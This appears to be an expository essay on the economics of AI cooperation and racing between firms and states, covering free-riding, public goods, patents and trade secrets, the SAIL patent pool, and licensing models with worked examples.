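# International cooperation on AI development and the incentives to free-ride in a technology race

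## What can be shared in AI development, and the two ways to free-ride

Companies and governments in different countries can cooperate on AI development by building AI together, giving one another access to it, or agreeing on limits to it. Such arrangements range from a licence between two firms to proposals for a laboratory shared by many states. Cooperation appeals partly because rivals who work separately pay for much of the same work twice. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review backed by 29 governments.

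Cooperation of this kind is vulnerable to what economists call free-riding, which means benefiting from others' contributions without making one's own. An AI developer can free-ride on research by using another developer's results without paying for them. It can also free-ride on restraint by pressing ahead while benefiting from the lower risk created when others slow down for safety. Both happen within a technology race, a competition in which the first to arrive wins a prize that later arrivals get only in part or not at all.

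### What developers can share

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one party's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can prevent others from using it. The things that AI developers might share differ in both properties.

| What is shared | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can the owner shut outsiders out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research ideas | No | Only through secrecy or a patent | Public good after open publication |
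| Model weights | No | Yes, until someone leaks or releases them | Club good, then public good |
| Paid access to a model | No, until the servers are full | Yes | Club good |
| Chips and computing power | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Safety findings | No | The finding, yes; the lower risk it brings, no | Public good after open publication |

A public good is something that nobody can be prevented from using and that one party's use does not diminish. Ideas are close to being public goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* distinguishes the idea of a steam engine, which is a public good unless a patent protects it, from any particular steam engine, which only its owner can run. A published method for training a model is like the idea of a steam engine, because many rivals can use it at once and the laboratory that published it cannot withdraw it.

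When one laboratory uses an hour of computing on the chips that train AI, nobody else can use that hour, and renting the chips out does not change that. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing the use of AI, notes that a handful of wealthy countries hold most of the advanced chips. Other countries have to rent from them.

Paid access to an AI model is a club good, meaning that many people can share it but non-members can be excluded. Customers send questions to a model that stays on the company's computers, and the company can close any account. *Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) adds that such sharing is free of rivalry only up to a congestion point, after which one customer's use slows another's. Club goods are among the easier cases for cooperation. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021), a review of research on collective action in AI, notes that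 group and individual interests are typically easy to align when a good is excludable and non-rival, since the supplier can restrict it to those who have paid and one customer's use leaves no less for others.

Model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, are harder to classify. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists them in a table of data goods as "excludable until leaked". Radio broadcasts were a public good, open to anyone with a receiver, until digital technology turned them into a club good by letting broadcasters shut out people who had not paid. Weights change from a club good to a public good when they leak, and there is no practical way to reverse this once copies are in circulation.

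Some developers make that move on purpose by publishing an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) distinguishes releases of the weights alone from releases that also include the training data, code and documentation. The fuller releases are far more helpful to outsiders who want to build the next model themselves.

The difference between sharing access to a model and sharing its weights also matters between governments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes two ways a joint project could serve its member states. The project could run one central model for users everywhere, or it could give the model to a licensed company in each state. If it runs the model centrally, it can cut off a member that breaks the rules, but once it has handed the model over, it has to rely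 on the licensee's promises and the technical locks on the model.

Safety findings need more care than the other rows of the table because a laboratory can keep a method for detecting dangerous behaviour to itself, but everyone benefits if using it lowers the chance of a worldwide accident. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction. It treats safety as the shared good, while the tools for producing it may be excludable, and the computing power and specialist staff behind them are rival as well. The paper also explains that a country might withhold such tools, even though sharing them would make AI safer for everyone, because safety techniques often overlap with techniques for making models more capable, so sharing them can erode the country's lead.

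How much this overlap should limit sharing between rivals depends on what is shared. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that all nations and companies have an interest in sharing certain safety research and information, even with competitors. Other safety work may be riskier to share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of general software for safety research, which could also speed up work on more powerful models.

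### Spillovers, and why each party waits for the other to pay

A spillover is the part of one party's research results that others get without paying for it. Suppose a laboratory spends a year finding a cheaper way to train models and publishes it. A rival adopts the method within weeks, without paying for the failed attempts that preceded it.

Zhang and Zhang include spillovers in a mathematical model of competing AI firms, in which each firm chooses how far to close off its technology. Closing brings more profit now, but the firm loses future users, reputation and technical progress, so it keeps closing until the gains and losses balance. They derive that firms choose more secrecy than would be best for society. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a firm absorbs more from others the more open it is itself, so a closed firm loses access to its rivals' ideas. In reality, a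 company can free-ride by reading every paper its rivals publish and publishing none of its own.

Zhang and Zhang also score AI models from 0 to 1 for how closely they resemble public goods. GPT-2, from 2019, scores 0.86, and GPT-4, from 2023, scores 0.37. The drop is believable, since OpenAI released GPT-2's weights but not GPT-4's. The exact figures are less reliable because the score counts spare capacity, openness and effects on outsiders equally, and Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that other weightings could change the models' ranking.

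An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. The concept helps explain why a good that everyone wants may still not be produced. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with two people and a radio station, and its numbers also fit two AI developers and a shared safety test. If the test is worth 100 to each developer and costs 150 to build, they ought to build it, since it is worth 200 to them together.

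- If both contribute, each pays 75 and comes out 25 ahead.
- If only one contributes, it pays the full 150 and loses 50, while the other gains 100 for nothing.
- If neither contributes, there is no test and both stay at zero.

Each developer is better off not contributing, whatever the other does. In equilibrium, neither contributes, although both would prefer that both did.

The result depends on the numbers. If the test is worth 160 to the larger developer, that developer gains 10 even when it pays the whole cost, so it builds the test and the smaller one rides free. The economist Mancur Olson called such a group "privileged", and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might supply some AI safety in this way, for their own reasons. Free-riding in such a case is unfair, but the good is still provided.

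### Free-riding on research and free-riding on restraint

In 2026, Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's technology, The Decoder reported. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. If Kratsios is right, Moonshot was free-riding by obtaining some of the results of research that Anthropic had paid for.

The standard example of free-riding on restraint is older. In March 2023 thousands of researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The philosopher Tim Juvshik, in *AI Has a ‘Free Rider’ Problem*, objected that companies that kept going could free-ride on any that paused, getting ahead and later enjoying the benefits of safer AI along with everyone else. The public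 good in this example is the reduced danger. Juvshik also calls AI itself a public good and compares it to a subway, but economists reserve the term for goods that people can't be excluded from, and subways have turnstiles and AI companies can close accounts.

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, classifies global public goods by what it takes to supply them, and his classification helps explain why the two problems behave so differently. Knowledge is a "single best effort" good, which one capable country or coalition can produce for everybody, and enforcement is not normally a problem. Nuclear non-proliferation is a "mutual restraint" good, which exists only as long as countries refrain from doing something, and this is hard to enforce. AI Impacts (2016), a research group, applied the classification to AI, placing the technical problems of AI safety in the first group and avoiding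 a dangerous race in the second.

The scheme assumes that governments lead AI development. Companies lead it now, but the same contrast applies to them. A rich developer may find research worth paying for even when others copy some of it, but no developer can slow down on behalf of the others. If one stops and five continue, the one that stopped loses its position in the race and the risk hardly falls.

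This is also why a remedy for one problem may not fix the other. A patent can stop a rival from copying an invention, but the rival can still race ahead by another route. A company could obey an enforced speed limit on training and still copy everything its competitors produce. A remedy for one problem can also make the other worse. If developers gave their research away, nobody would need to copy it covertly, but more parties would reach the frontier, and the others would need each of them to show restraint.

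In September 2026, the heads of rival AI companies called for restraint, though the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* warned that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has since published a second essay in favour of pacing, or deliberately developing AI more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants to pace.

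Companies further back have reason to see a slowdown differently. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports critics' fear that a slowdown among the largest firms would consolidate their power just as others are trying to catch up. Followers gain ground if only the leaders slow down, but stay where they are if everybody does. It can also be hard to tell who is really holding back. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the danger that countries may sign a safety agreement and secretly continue development through classified programmes or private companies.

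### Who is racing in December 2026

A frontier developer is a firm or state project that builds AI models at or near the highest current capability. The leading ones are the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, followed by Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which release open-weight models. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that frontier companies see others in their own country as competitors, as well as those abroad.

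Open-weight models trail the best closed models by months, and the size of the gap depends on the test. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index of general ability and found when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337, which an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have had private models at these levels sooner, so the true gaps could be larger.

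Government testers have found longer lags for other models. In April, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the same model and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on computer-hacking tasks and found them level with closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). For most of 2025, that gap was six to ten months. It may not keep shrinking. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that the lag could be as long as nine months, partly because of limits on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation.

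Governments back their own developers, and some also control access to the chips that others need. The United States and China matter most. France and the United Arab Emirates have second-tier developers, Mistral and G42 respectively, while most other countries have neither frontier models nor the chips to train them.

### What firms want and what states want

Firms compete in the AI race for profit, including those that give their model weights away. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. According to figures collected by CAISI, its market value rose from $7 billion to $65 billion by mid-July, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. Investors were evidently paying for the position they expected the company to reach.

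States care about income too, but they also care about security and standing. CAISI's tasks include assessing the AI systems of "adversary" countries, and NIST, its parent agency, describes CAISI as part of the effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". Fear also motivates states. AI Impacts expected that other countries would see any country close to building a vastly superhuman system as a serious threat, whatever its intentions.

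The two sets of aims can conflict within one country. CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the US president was under pressure to respond to the success of Chinese models, which many companies prefer to more powerful but more expensive American ones. A customer who saves money on a Chinese model has no reason to consider the harm to American standing. Williams (2026) argues in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

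This difference between firms and governments affects which bargains are possible. A firm may sell part of its lead for a high enough price. A government that believes its security depends on the lead may refuse any price, or may forbid its firms to sell. A lasting arrangement has to satisfy both while copying and racing remain tempting. The question is therefore when sharing or joint development can last, given that each party can do better by taking without giving.

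## Patents and trade secrets: how they reward research and discourage sharing

Patents are the usual legal remedy for free-riding on research. A government gives an inventor the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally for 20 years from filing, and in return the inventor must publish how it works. Keller (2026), in *Every Patent Is a Spy Report*, calls this a simple bargain that the patent system has rested on for more than two centuries.

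Without a patent, the laboratory that spends a year finding a cheaper way to train models can either publish the method and watch rivals adopt it within weeks, or keep it secret. A patent lets it publish the method and still charge anyone who uses it. Rivals can learn from the patent document immediately and use the method for free after 20 years.

The bargain works less well between countries. A patent applies only in the countries that granted it, but anyone in the world can read it. If an American laboratory patents its training method only in the United States, a Chinese laboratory can use the method in China without paying, and the same is true in reverse. Keller calls patent filings the world's largest open-source intelligence database.

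An inventor who dislikes the terms of a patent can rely on a trade secret instead. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't have it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Trade secret law punishes theft and broken promises of confidentiality, but unlike a patent, it doesn't stop a rival who works out the same thing independently. A secret has no expiry date, and its owner never has to publish it.

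### How a patent race wastes effort

A patent gives the whole prize to one firm, which can lead firms to spend too much on research. Two classic papers analyse this problem, *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) and *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980). When a firm in a race decides how much to invest, it counts the improvement in its own chance of winning but ignores that much of this improvement comes from reducing its rivals' chances.

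The simplest version is a contest for a prize worth V, in which each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A firm that spends x while its rivals together spend y expects to earn Vx/(x + y) − x. Another dollar of spending raises its expected winnings by Vy/(x + y)², so it keeps spending until that amount falls to one dollar. With n identical firms, y is (n − 1)x, and each firm spends V(n − 1)/n².

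For a prize of 100 the formula gives these results:

| Number of firms | Each spends | Total spending | Each expects to earn, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

To see why two firms settle at 25, suppose one already spends that much. If the other raises its spending from 20 to 25, its chance of winning rises from 44.4% to 50%, a gain worth 5.6 for a cost of 5. Going on to 30 would add only 4.5 for another 5, so the firm stops at 25. Its rival loses the same 5.6 that it gains, so the two firms together gain nothing from the extra spending.

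The two firms would do better by agreeing to spend 5 each. Each would still have an even chance of winning and would expect to earn 45 instead of 25. But that agreement is not an equilibrium, because a firm that secretly raised its spending to 17 would win about 77% of the time and expect to earn about 60.

This contest exaggerates the waste because spending decides only who wins, and the invention arrives regardless. In Loury's model, each firm's completion date is uncertain, but a firm that invests more finishes earlier on average. The firm's chance of having won by a given date is its share of the total effort multiplied by the chance that any firm has finished by then. As more firms enter, each invests less, as in the table, but the first success still comes sooner. If two firms each make breakthroughs at a rate of 0.1 a year, the average wait is five years. With five firms at a rate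 of 0.08 each, it is two and a half. Some of the additional spending therefore brings the invention sooner, which may be worth a lot if the invention is a medicine.

Loury still finds that firms spend too much on research. For any given number of firms, each invests more than would be best for all of them together, and too many firms enter. If research has to reach a certain scale before it becomes efficient, firms keep entering until none expects a profit. Dasgupta and Stiglitz also find that competition in research can push innovation past the socially best level, and that the market may produce research that moves too fast and takes too few technical gambles. Only later race models include danger to outsiders, which they add as a shared risk of catastrophe.

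The overspending result depends on the winner's prize being as large as the invention's value to society, but spillovers make the prize smaller. If a new training method is worth 300 to the world but its inventor can collect only 100, firms might spend too little even while racing each other. Free-riding on research therefore lowers spending while the patent race raises it, and neither paper can show which effect is larger in AI.

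The argument also applies to other prizes for arriving first, such as customers and investment. If the firm that comes second also earns something, the incentive to race depends on how much more the winner earns. Stronger patents widen that gap, which increases both the incentive to do research and the intensity of the race, while easy copying narrows it and reduces both.

### Why research partners hold back

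Joint research could avoid some of this duplication, but patents give the partners new reasons to withhold results from each other. One is that in most countries an inventor who makes an invention public before applying for a patent loses the right to one, though the United States allows a year's grace. A partner with a promising result therefore has reason to keep it out of joint meetings until its lawyers have filed. A confidentiality agreement solves the legal problem but may not remove the fear that the other side will file a similar claim first. Until the application is filed, the other partner may be paying for experiments that have already been done.

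Ownership is harder when staff from two laboratories invent something together. Both laboratories usually own the invention, but their rights depend on the country. In the United States, each co-owner can use and license it without asking the other or sharing the income, so one partner could license it to the other's closest competitor. In Britain and Japan, a co-owner needs the other's consent to grant a licence. An international project may be subject to both rules for the same invention.

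Partners can also block each other. Suppose one laboratory patents a training method and the other patents an improvement to it. Neither can use the improved method without the other's permission, because both patents cover it. If they can't agree on a price, the improved method goes unused.

The usual remedy is a contract that separates what each partner brings (the "background") from what they create together (the "foreground"). Each partner lists its background at the start, keeps ownership of it, and licenses it to the other for the project. The partners also agree on who will own the foreground. They may give each invention to whoever made it, divide the rights by field of use, or make one partner the owner and guarantee the other a licence. A good contract also covers what happens to the background licences when the project ends, because the foreground may be useless without them. Horizon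 Europe, the European Union's research programme, makes a similar separation in its standard grant agreement.

AI makes that line hard to draw. If one partner's training method and the other's data both go into a model, nobody can later divide the weights into two shares, so the contract has to name an owner before training starts. Engineers who have seen a partner's secret background methods also can't forget them when they return to their own employer. In Bloomberg Government's *The AI Patent Litigation War Hasn't Started* (2026), the patent lawyer Alexis Cohen advises AI companies to check that their agreements with joint developers protect trade secrets, and to establish where jointly developed material is stored and who can access it. She cites a case in which a US appeals court ruled against a company because it had not defined its alleged secrets well enough. A company that wants legal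 protection therefore has to describe its secrets precisely in writing, as it also must when listing its background.

Defenders reply that patents make sharing safer. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. An inventor with a patent can show the invention to a possible partner and sue if the partner uses it without a licence, while a firm with only a secret has to trust the partner or say very little. On this view, the delay before filing is a small drawback compared with being able to talk freely afterwards and to license the technology at all.

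I think this is true when patents are easy to get and infringement is easy to detect, as with a drug or a machine part.

 

AI companies train their models inside their own data centres, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has copied a rival's training method. Patenting a method would reveal to competitors how it works, and the owner would have little chance of catching any who copied it.

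### What AI developers do

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies building the strongest models, file very few patents. IFI Claims, a patent-data company, counted 27 US applications by OpenAI in 2025 and seven by Anthropic, according to Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate*. DeepSeek and xAI filed none on AI. Samsung filed 682, Google 671 and Microsoft 585. Patent offices typically publish an application 18 months after filing, so these counts may partly reflect decisions from 2023 or 2024, when Anthropic was much smaller. The gap is too wide for the delay alone to explain.

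WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, surveyed patents on AI that generates text, images and other content. Its *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) concludes that OpenAI relies mainly on trade secrets and speed. The company's few patents cover product features such as code generation, image generation and text editing, not the basic design of its models. This fits the problem of detecting infringement, since anyone can see what a competitor's product does.

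Patent applications are usually published eighteen months after filing. That is twice the longest estimate of how far Chinese models trail American ones, so a method may be out of date before its application is public.

American law adds another obstacle by barring patents on abstract ideas. Foley & Lardner's *Global AI Patent Surge* reports that US examiners and courts often put AI inventions in this category, while China, Japan and South Korea are more permissive. In 2025 a US appeals court held that applying generic machine-learning techniques in a new setting is not enough by itself for a patent. But the law can't be the main reason why some leading laboratories file so little, since Google files hundreds of applications under the same rules and DeepSeek files none despite the easier rules in China.

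Employees can take trade secrets with them when they leave, and Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that AI companies are suing competitors and former staff, partly because they have so few other protections. Secrecy is also worse for cooperation than patents are, because a patented method eventually becomes free for everyone, while a laboratory can keep a secret indefinitely as its rivals spend money rediscovering it.

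China has a large lead when generative AI patents are counted by country. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) counts patent families, each of which groups the filings for one invention. Patent offices around the world published more than 56,000 generative AI families in 2024 and 2025, and inventors in China accounted for over 43,000 of them, or roughly three quarters. In 2025 alone the world total was 37,808, of which the United States had about 4,380 (12%) and Japan 3,835 (10%). Nearly 3,000 of Japan's families came from one company, the technology investor SoftBank.

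These numbers are a poor measure of who has the best models or who could stop others from using an invention. They include applications that may never become patents. Only about 9% of the patent families published in 2025 extended to two or more countries, and WIPO notes that Chinese applicants file mostly at home. A patent that exists only in China doesn't restrict a laboratory in California, which can read the published application and use the method for free.

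### The Shared AI License Foundation

Some companies have tried to remove patents as an obstacle by licensing them to one another. On 8 April 2026, Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and the biotechnology company Genentech launched the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL). The payments company Block and the design-software company Figma joined as members, and eBay and TD Bank Group joined as board observers.

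Members of the patent commons let one another use their patents on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies build AI products on. Scherer (2026) reports in *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* that the licence also covers supporting software, including training software. It excludes hardware, user applications, user interfaces and versions of a model built for a particular field. Members pay no royalties, only a fee of $25,000 a year, with discounts for smaller companies. According to CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026), the licence is worldwide, but members can't pass it on.

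Companies have made similar arrangements since the sewing-machine makers of the mid-19th century. Marks & Clerk's *SAIL Foundation* also cites video compression and mobile phone networks. In those industries, every manufacturer had to follow the same technical standard and so needed the same patents. AI developers have no such standard, and a laboratory that trains its models differently from everyone else may not need SAIL's patents.

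The members contribute very unequally. Scherer cites an analysis in which IBM supplies about 60% of the qualifying patents, Microsoft 32% and Anthropic 0.3%, so Anthropic gets access to far more patents than it offers. But IBM is less generous than its share suggests. Its qualifying patents make up only about 4% of its portfolio, compared with 41% for Anthropic, and IBM keeps full rights over its patents on hardware and applications.

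SAIL members receive permission to use inventions that are already public. The licence doesn't require them to share model weights, training data or trade secrets, which contain most of the leading laboratories' valuable research. SAIL therefore reduces the risk of lawsuits among its members but does much less to spread knowledge.

Even that risk has been small so far. Cohen counts more than 32,000 new patents in the main machine-learning category in 2025, but only 53 lawsuits over such patents in US district courts that year. She expects many more lawsuits, as happened with smartphones. The Shared AI License Foundation (2026) is worried about companies that buy patents to sue, but its licence can't stop a non-member from suing. *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation* (Quinn, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Many Worlds 2T Innovations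 had sued OpenAI over five AI patents. Membership of SAIL would have given OpenAI no defence, because Many Worlds is not a member.

OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet, Nvidia and xAI had not joined SAIL when it launched. In *Microsoft's Choi says AI needs new IP playbook* (Scherer, 2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution says several top firms want to keep their tools proprietary because their businesses are doing well. Firms may also have little reason to join, because non-members can use the same published methods without paying the fee as long as members rarely sue. SAIL is modeled on the Open Invention Network, whose thousands of members agree not to use their patents against the Linux operating system. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation thinks SAIL's membership could "snowball" in the same way. SAIL was still looking for members at the end of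 May, according to Scherer.

No Chinese company belongs to SAIL. Linda Biel, managing director of Jamster Capital, which runs SAIL for its members, told Scherer that the foundation hasn't ruled them out but doesn't want to admit anyone with a history of ignoring intellectual property rights. Yehua Zhang, a technology lawyer who practises in China, has proposed that the Chinese government set up a patent-sharing pool on the same model.

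## When a leader gains by licensing its technology to a rival

The members of a patent pool license inventions that anyone can already read about. A leader gives up more when it licenses unpublished methods or model weights to a direct competitor, which will use them to win the leader's customers. The leader still gains if the competitor pays more than the leader loses in sales. Such a licence also addresses free-riding on research, since the competitor pays for what it uses.

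Economists have studied these licensing deals since the 1960s, usually assuming that an invention lowers the cost of making a product. That assumption fits AI fairly well, because a better training method lets a company offer the same service for less money.

### What an inventor can charge

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, analysed an inventor who licenses an invention to many competing firms. Suppose a product costs 40 to make, competition keeps its price at 40, and the invention cuts the cost to 20. The inventor can charge a royalty of 20 per unit. Firms are no worse off, the price stays at 40, and the inventor collects the whole saving. If demand is 100 units minus the price, customers buy 60 units and the inventor earns 1,200.

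When an invention cuts costs by a very large amount, the inventor earns more by charging a royalty below the full saving. If the cost falls from 70 to 20, for example, charging a royalty of 40 instead of 50 lowers the price from 70 to 60, and the extra sales more than make up for the lower royalty. Economists call such an invention "drastic", meaning that a monopolist using it would charge less than the old cost.

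Arrow compared this outside inventor with an existing monopolist. The monopolist earns 900 with costs of 40, and the invention would raise that to 1,600. Its gain of 700 is smaller than the outside inventor's 1,200. A firm has less reason to invent when the invention would replace profits it already earns.

Unlike the inventor in Arrow's model, an AI developer usually has customers it could lose to a licensee, so its licence fee has to make up for those lost sales.

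### How a licence changes two rivals' profits

In a simple example, a leader and a follower sell the same product. Each chooses how much to produce, and the price is 100 minus their total output. The leader's cost is 20 per unit and the follower's is 40.

A firm with cost c that produces q while its rival produces r earns (100 − q − r − c)q. Its best output is therefore (100 − r − c)/2. If the rival's cost is d, solving the two firms' conditions together gives an equilibrium output of (100 − 2c + d)/3, and the firm's profit is the square of that output. A licence lowers the follower's cost to 20, with these results:

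| | No licence | Licence for a fixed fee | Licence with a royalty of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's output | 33.3 | 26.7 | 33.3 |
| Follower's output | 13.3 | 26.7 | 13.3 |
| Price | 53.3 | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| Leader's profit before licence income | 1,111 | 711 | 1,111 |
| Follower's profit before paying for the licence | 178 | 711 | 444 |
| Joint profit | 1,289 | 1,422 | 1,556 |

With a fixed-fee licence, the leader loses 400 in profit on its own sales and the follower gains 533 before the fee. Any fee between those amounts leaves both better off. At a fee of 450, for example, the leader ends up 50 ahead and the follower 83. Together the two firms gain 133 because each unit costs the follower 20 less to make, and that saving outweighs the loss from a lower price.

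That balance depends on the size of the lead. The next table keeps the leader's cost at 20 and raises the follower's.

| Follower's cost | Cost gap | Joint profit without a licence | Change in joint profit from a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 1,300 | +122 |
| 36 | 16 | 1,280 | +142 |
| 40 | 20 | 1,289 | +133 |
| 50 | 30 | 1,389 | +33 |
| 52 | 32 | 1,422 | 0 |
| 60 | 40 | 1,600 | −178 |

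The gain from licensing peaks at a small gap of 16 and then shrinks, so beyond that point the leader has less reason to share the further ahead it is. Above 32, licensing lowers the firms' joint profit, so no fixed fee can satisfy both. At 40, the follower can't sell anything without a licence, so the leader would give up a monopoly by licensing.

*On the Licensing of Innovations* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) models two firms that compete to develop an invention, may then license it for a fixed fee, and finally sell their products. The firms don't license major inventions, but equally efficient firms tend to license minor ones. If at least one of the two firms would refuse to license the invention, a firm that would refuse wins the race to develop it.

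Licensing becomes harder still if managers care about sales as well as profit. Hsu and Wang, in *On the Licensing of Innovations under Strategic Delegation*, let the owners of two firms choose how much weight their managers give to revenue. The managers then produce more and compete harder, which makes the leader's cost advantage more valuable and a licence less attractive. By their formula, when the leader's cost is 20, a fixed fee works only if the cost gap is no more than about 12, down from 32. Many AI companies spend heavily to win users before they make a profit, so the lower figure may fit them better.

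### Royalties and metered access

A royalty lets the leader license its technology without making the follower a stronger competitor. If the follower pays 20 for each unit, its cost per unit is still 40, so neither firm changes its output. The leader receives 20 on each of the follower's 13.3 units, or 267, which is twice the most it could gain from a fixed fee. In practice, the leader would charge slightly less than 20 to give the follower a reason to sign.

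Hsu and Wang note that a royalty works for any gap at which the follower could still sell something without a licence (here, any gap below 40). However, customers gain nothing from the royalty, whereas a fixed fee lowers the price and leaves them 333 better off.

The leader prefers a royalty because it has its own sales to protect. Kamien and Tauman (1986) found in *Fees versus royalties and the private value of a patent* that an outside inventor earns more from a fixed fee. Royalties are common in practice. In a 1984 survey that Hsu and Wang cite, 39% of licences used a royalty alone, 46% combined a royalty with a fee, and 13% used a fee alone.

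To collect a royalty, the leader has to know how much the follower produces. This is difficult once the follower has the technology on its own computers, since it can under-report its use or pass the technology to someone else.

Metered access to an AI model avoids the problem, because the leader runs the model itself and counts every token, or fragment of text, that the follower's customers send and receive. If the leader spends 20 to serve one unit and charges the follower 40, the profits are the same as with the royalty. The follower can use the model but doesn't learn how to build one, so it stays dependent on the leader.

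That dependence is also the weakness of metered access. If a company builds its product on a competitor's model, the competitor can raise the price or close the account. A government has even more reason to worry about being cut off, so either may prefer a worse model that it controls.

### How a licence can discourage research

A follower that can't get a licence may try to overtake the leader instead. Gallini pointed out in *Deterrence by market sharing* (1984) that an established firm may license its technology to a potential competitor to reduce the chance that the competitor develops something better.

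Suppose the follower in the worked example can spend 300 on research that has an even chance of lowering its cost to 10, below the leader's. Success would bring it a profit of 1,111. Without a licence it earns 178, so success would add 933. The expected gain is 467, which justifies the research. With a fixed-fee licence it already earns 711, so success would add only 400. The expected gain falls to 200, and the follower drops the project. The licence reduces the follower's incentive to innovate, just as existing profits do for Arrow's monopolist.

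The leader also gains from licensing. Without a licence, it has an even chance of earning 1,111 or, if the follower's research succeeds, 544. The average is 828, so the leader would accept a fee as low as 117, compared with 400 when the follower had no research plans. The follower would pay up to 367, so both firms can profit from a fee between 117 and 367, but the world loses a 50% chance of a better method.

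Licensing could slow a technology race by giving the follower less reason to catch up, but only if further research costs more than it is worth to a licensee. Otherwise, the follower would buy the licence and continue its research. A government that wants an independent AI industry might continue at almost any cost.

Gallini and Winter (1985), in *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation*, found that the possibility of licensing encourages research when firms' costs are similar and discourages it when their costs are far apart. Katz and Shapiro add that licensing can reduce the return on an invention if the licensee captures most of the gain. A follower has little reason to pay for research if it expects to license the leader's technology cheaply later.

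The licensed technology may also help the follower overtake the leader in the next round, which Choi (1995), in *A Dynamic Analysis of Licensing*, calls the "boomerang" effect. One protection is a grant-back clause, which requires the licensee to let the licensor use any improvements it makes. Some critics say these clauses weaken competition because a licensee that must share its improvements will do less research. A leader worried about being overtaken may see the licensee's reduced research as an advantage.

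### When a rival's access is a security risk

A state may lose security when a rival gains powerful technology, even if its own company receives a good price for the licence. L denotes this loss, measured in the same units as profit. The fixed-fee licence in the example creates a joint gain of 133 before L is counted, so no fee is acceptable to both sides once L exceeds 133. If L is 200, the leader's side needs at least 600 to break even, but the follower will pay no more than 533.

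The royalty creates a joint gain of 267, so licensing can remain worthwhile despite a larger loss. Metered access may also reduce that loss, L, because the rival never holds the weights and the leader can cut it off in a crisis. This doesn't remove the danger, since a rival can still do harm with a model running on someone else's servers.

The company that signs the licence doesn't bear L. If it sells for 500, it gains 100 even when the deal does 200 worth of harm to its country's security. Companies left to themselves would therefore sell too much, which is an argument for letting governments block such deals. But governments can also block too many, including sales that may do little harm, because they don't bear the lost profits and nobody can measure L.

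The follower's government might value the technology for its own security and add to the fee. If that benefit is worth G, the fixed-fee deal fails only when L exceeds 133 + G. Few governments would sell the technology to an enemy, even if both states valued it about equally and a sale was possible in theory, because the enemy could later use its new strength to take back more than it paid.

### Arrow's disclosure problem

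All these calculations assume that the follower knows what it is buying. Arrow's paradox makes that unlikely, because a buyer can't value an idea before seeing it and needn't pay for it afterwards. According to Hsu and Wang, the difficulty of judging an invention's value is the most prominent explanation for why competitors rarely license inventions to each other.

Arrow suggested that a buyer might offer the average value of similar information, but this can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. In the example, a method that lowers the follower's cost to 20 is worth 533 to the follower. If the follower thinks there is an even chance that the method won't work, it will pay at most 267 in advance. The leader knows that the method works and needs 400, so it refuses. A royalty helps here as well, because the follower pays only if it uses the method.

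The paradox affects finished AI models less than training methods. A customer can try a model on its own work for a few dollars without learning how the developer trained it. A laboratory with a secret training method can publish test scores, but a rival can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from the method and how much from more computing power or better data.

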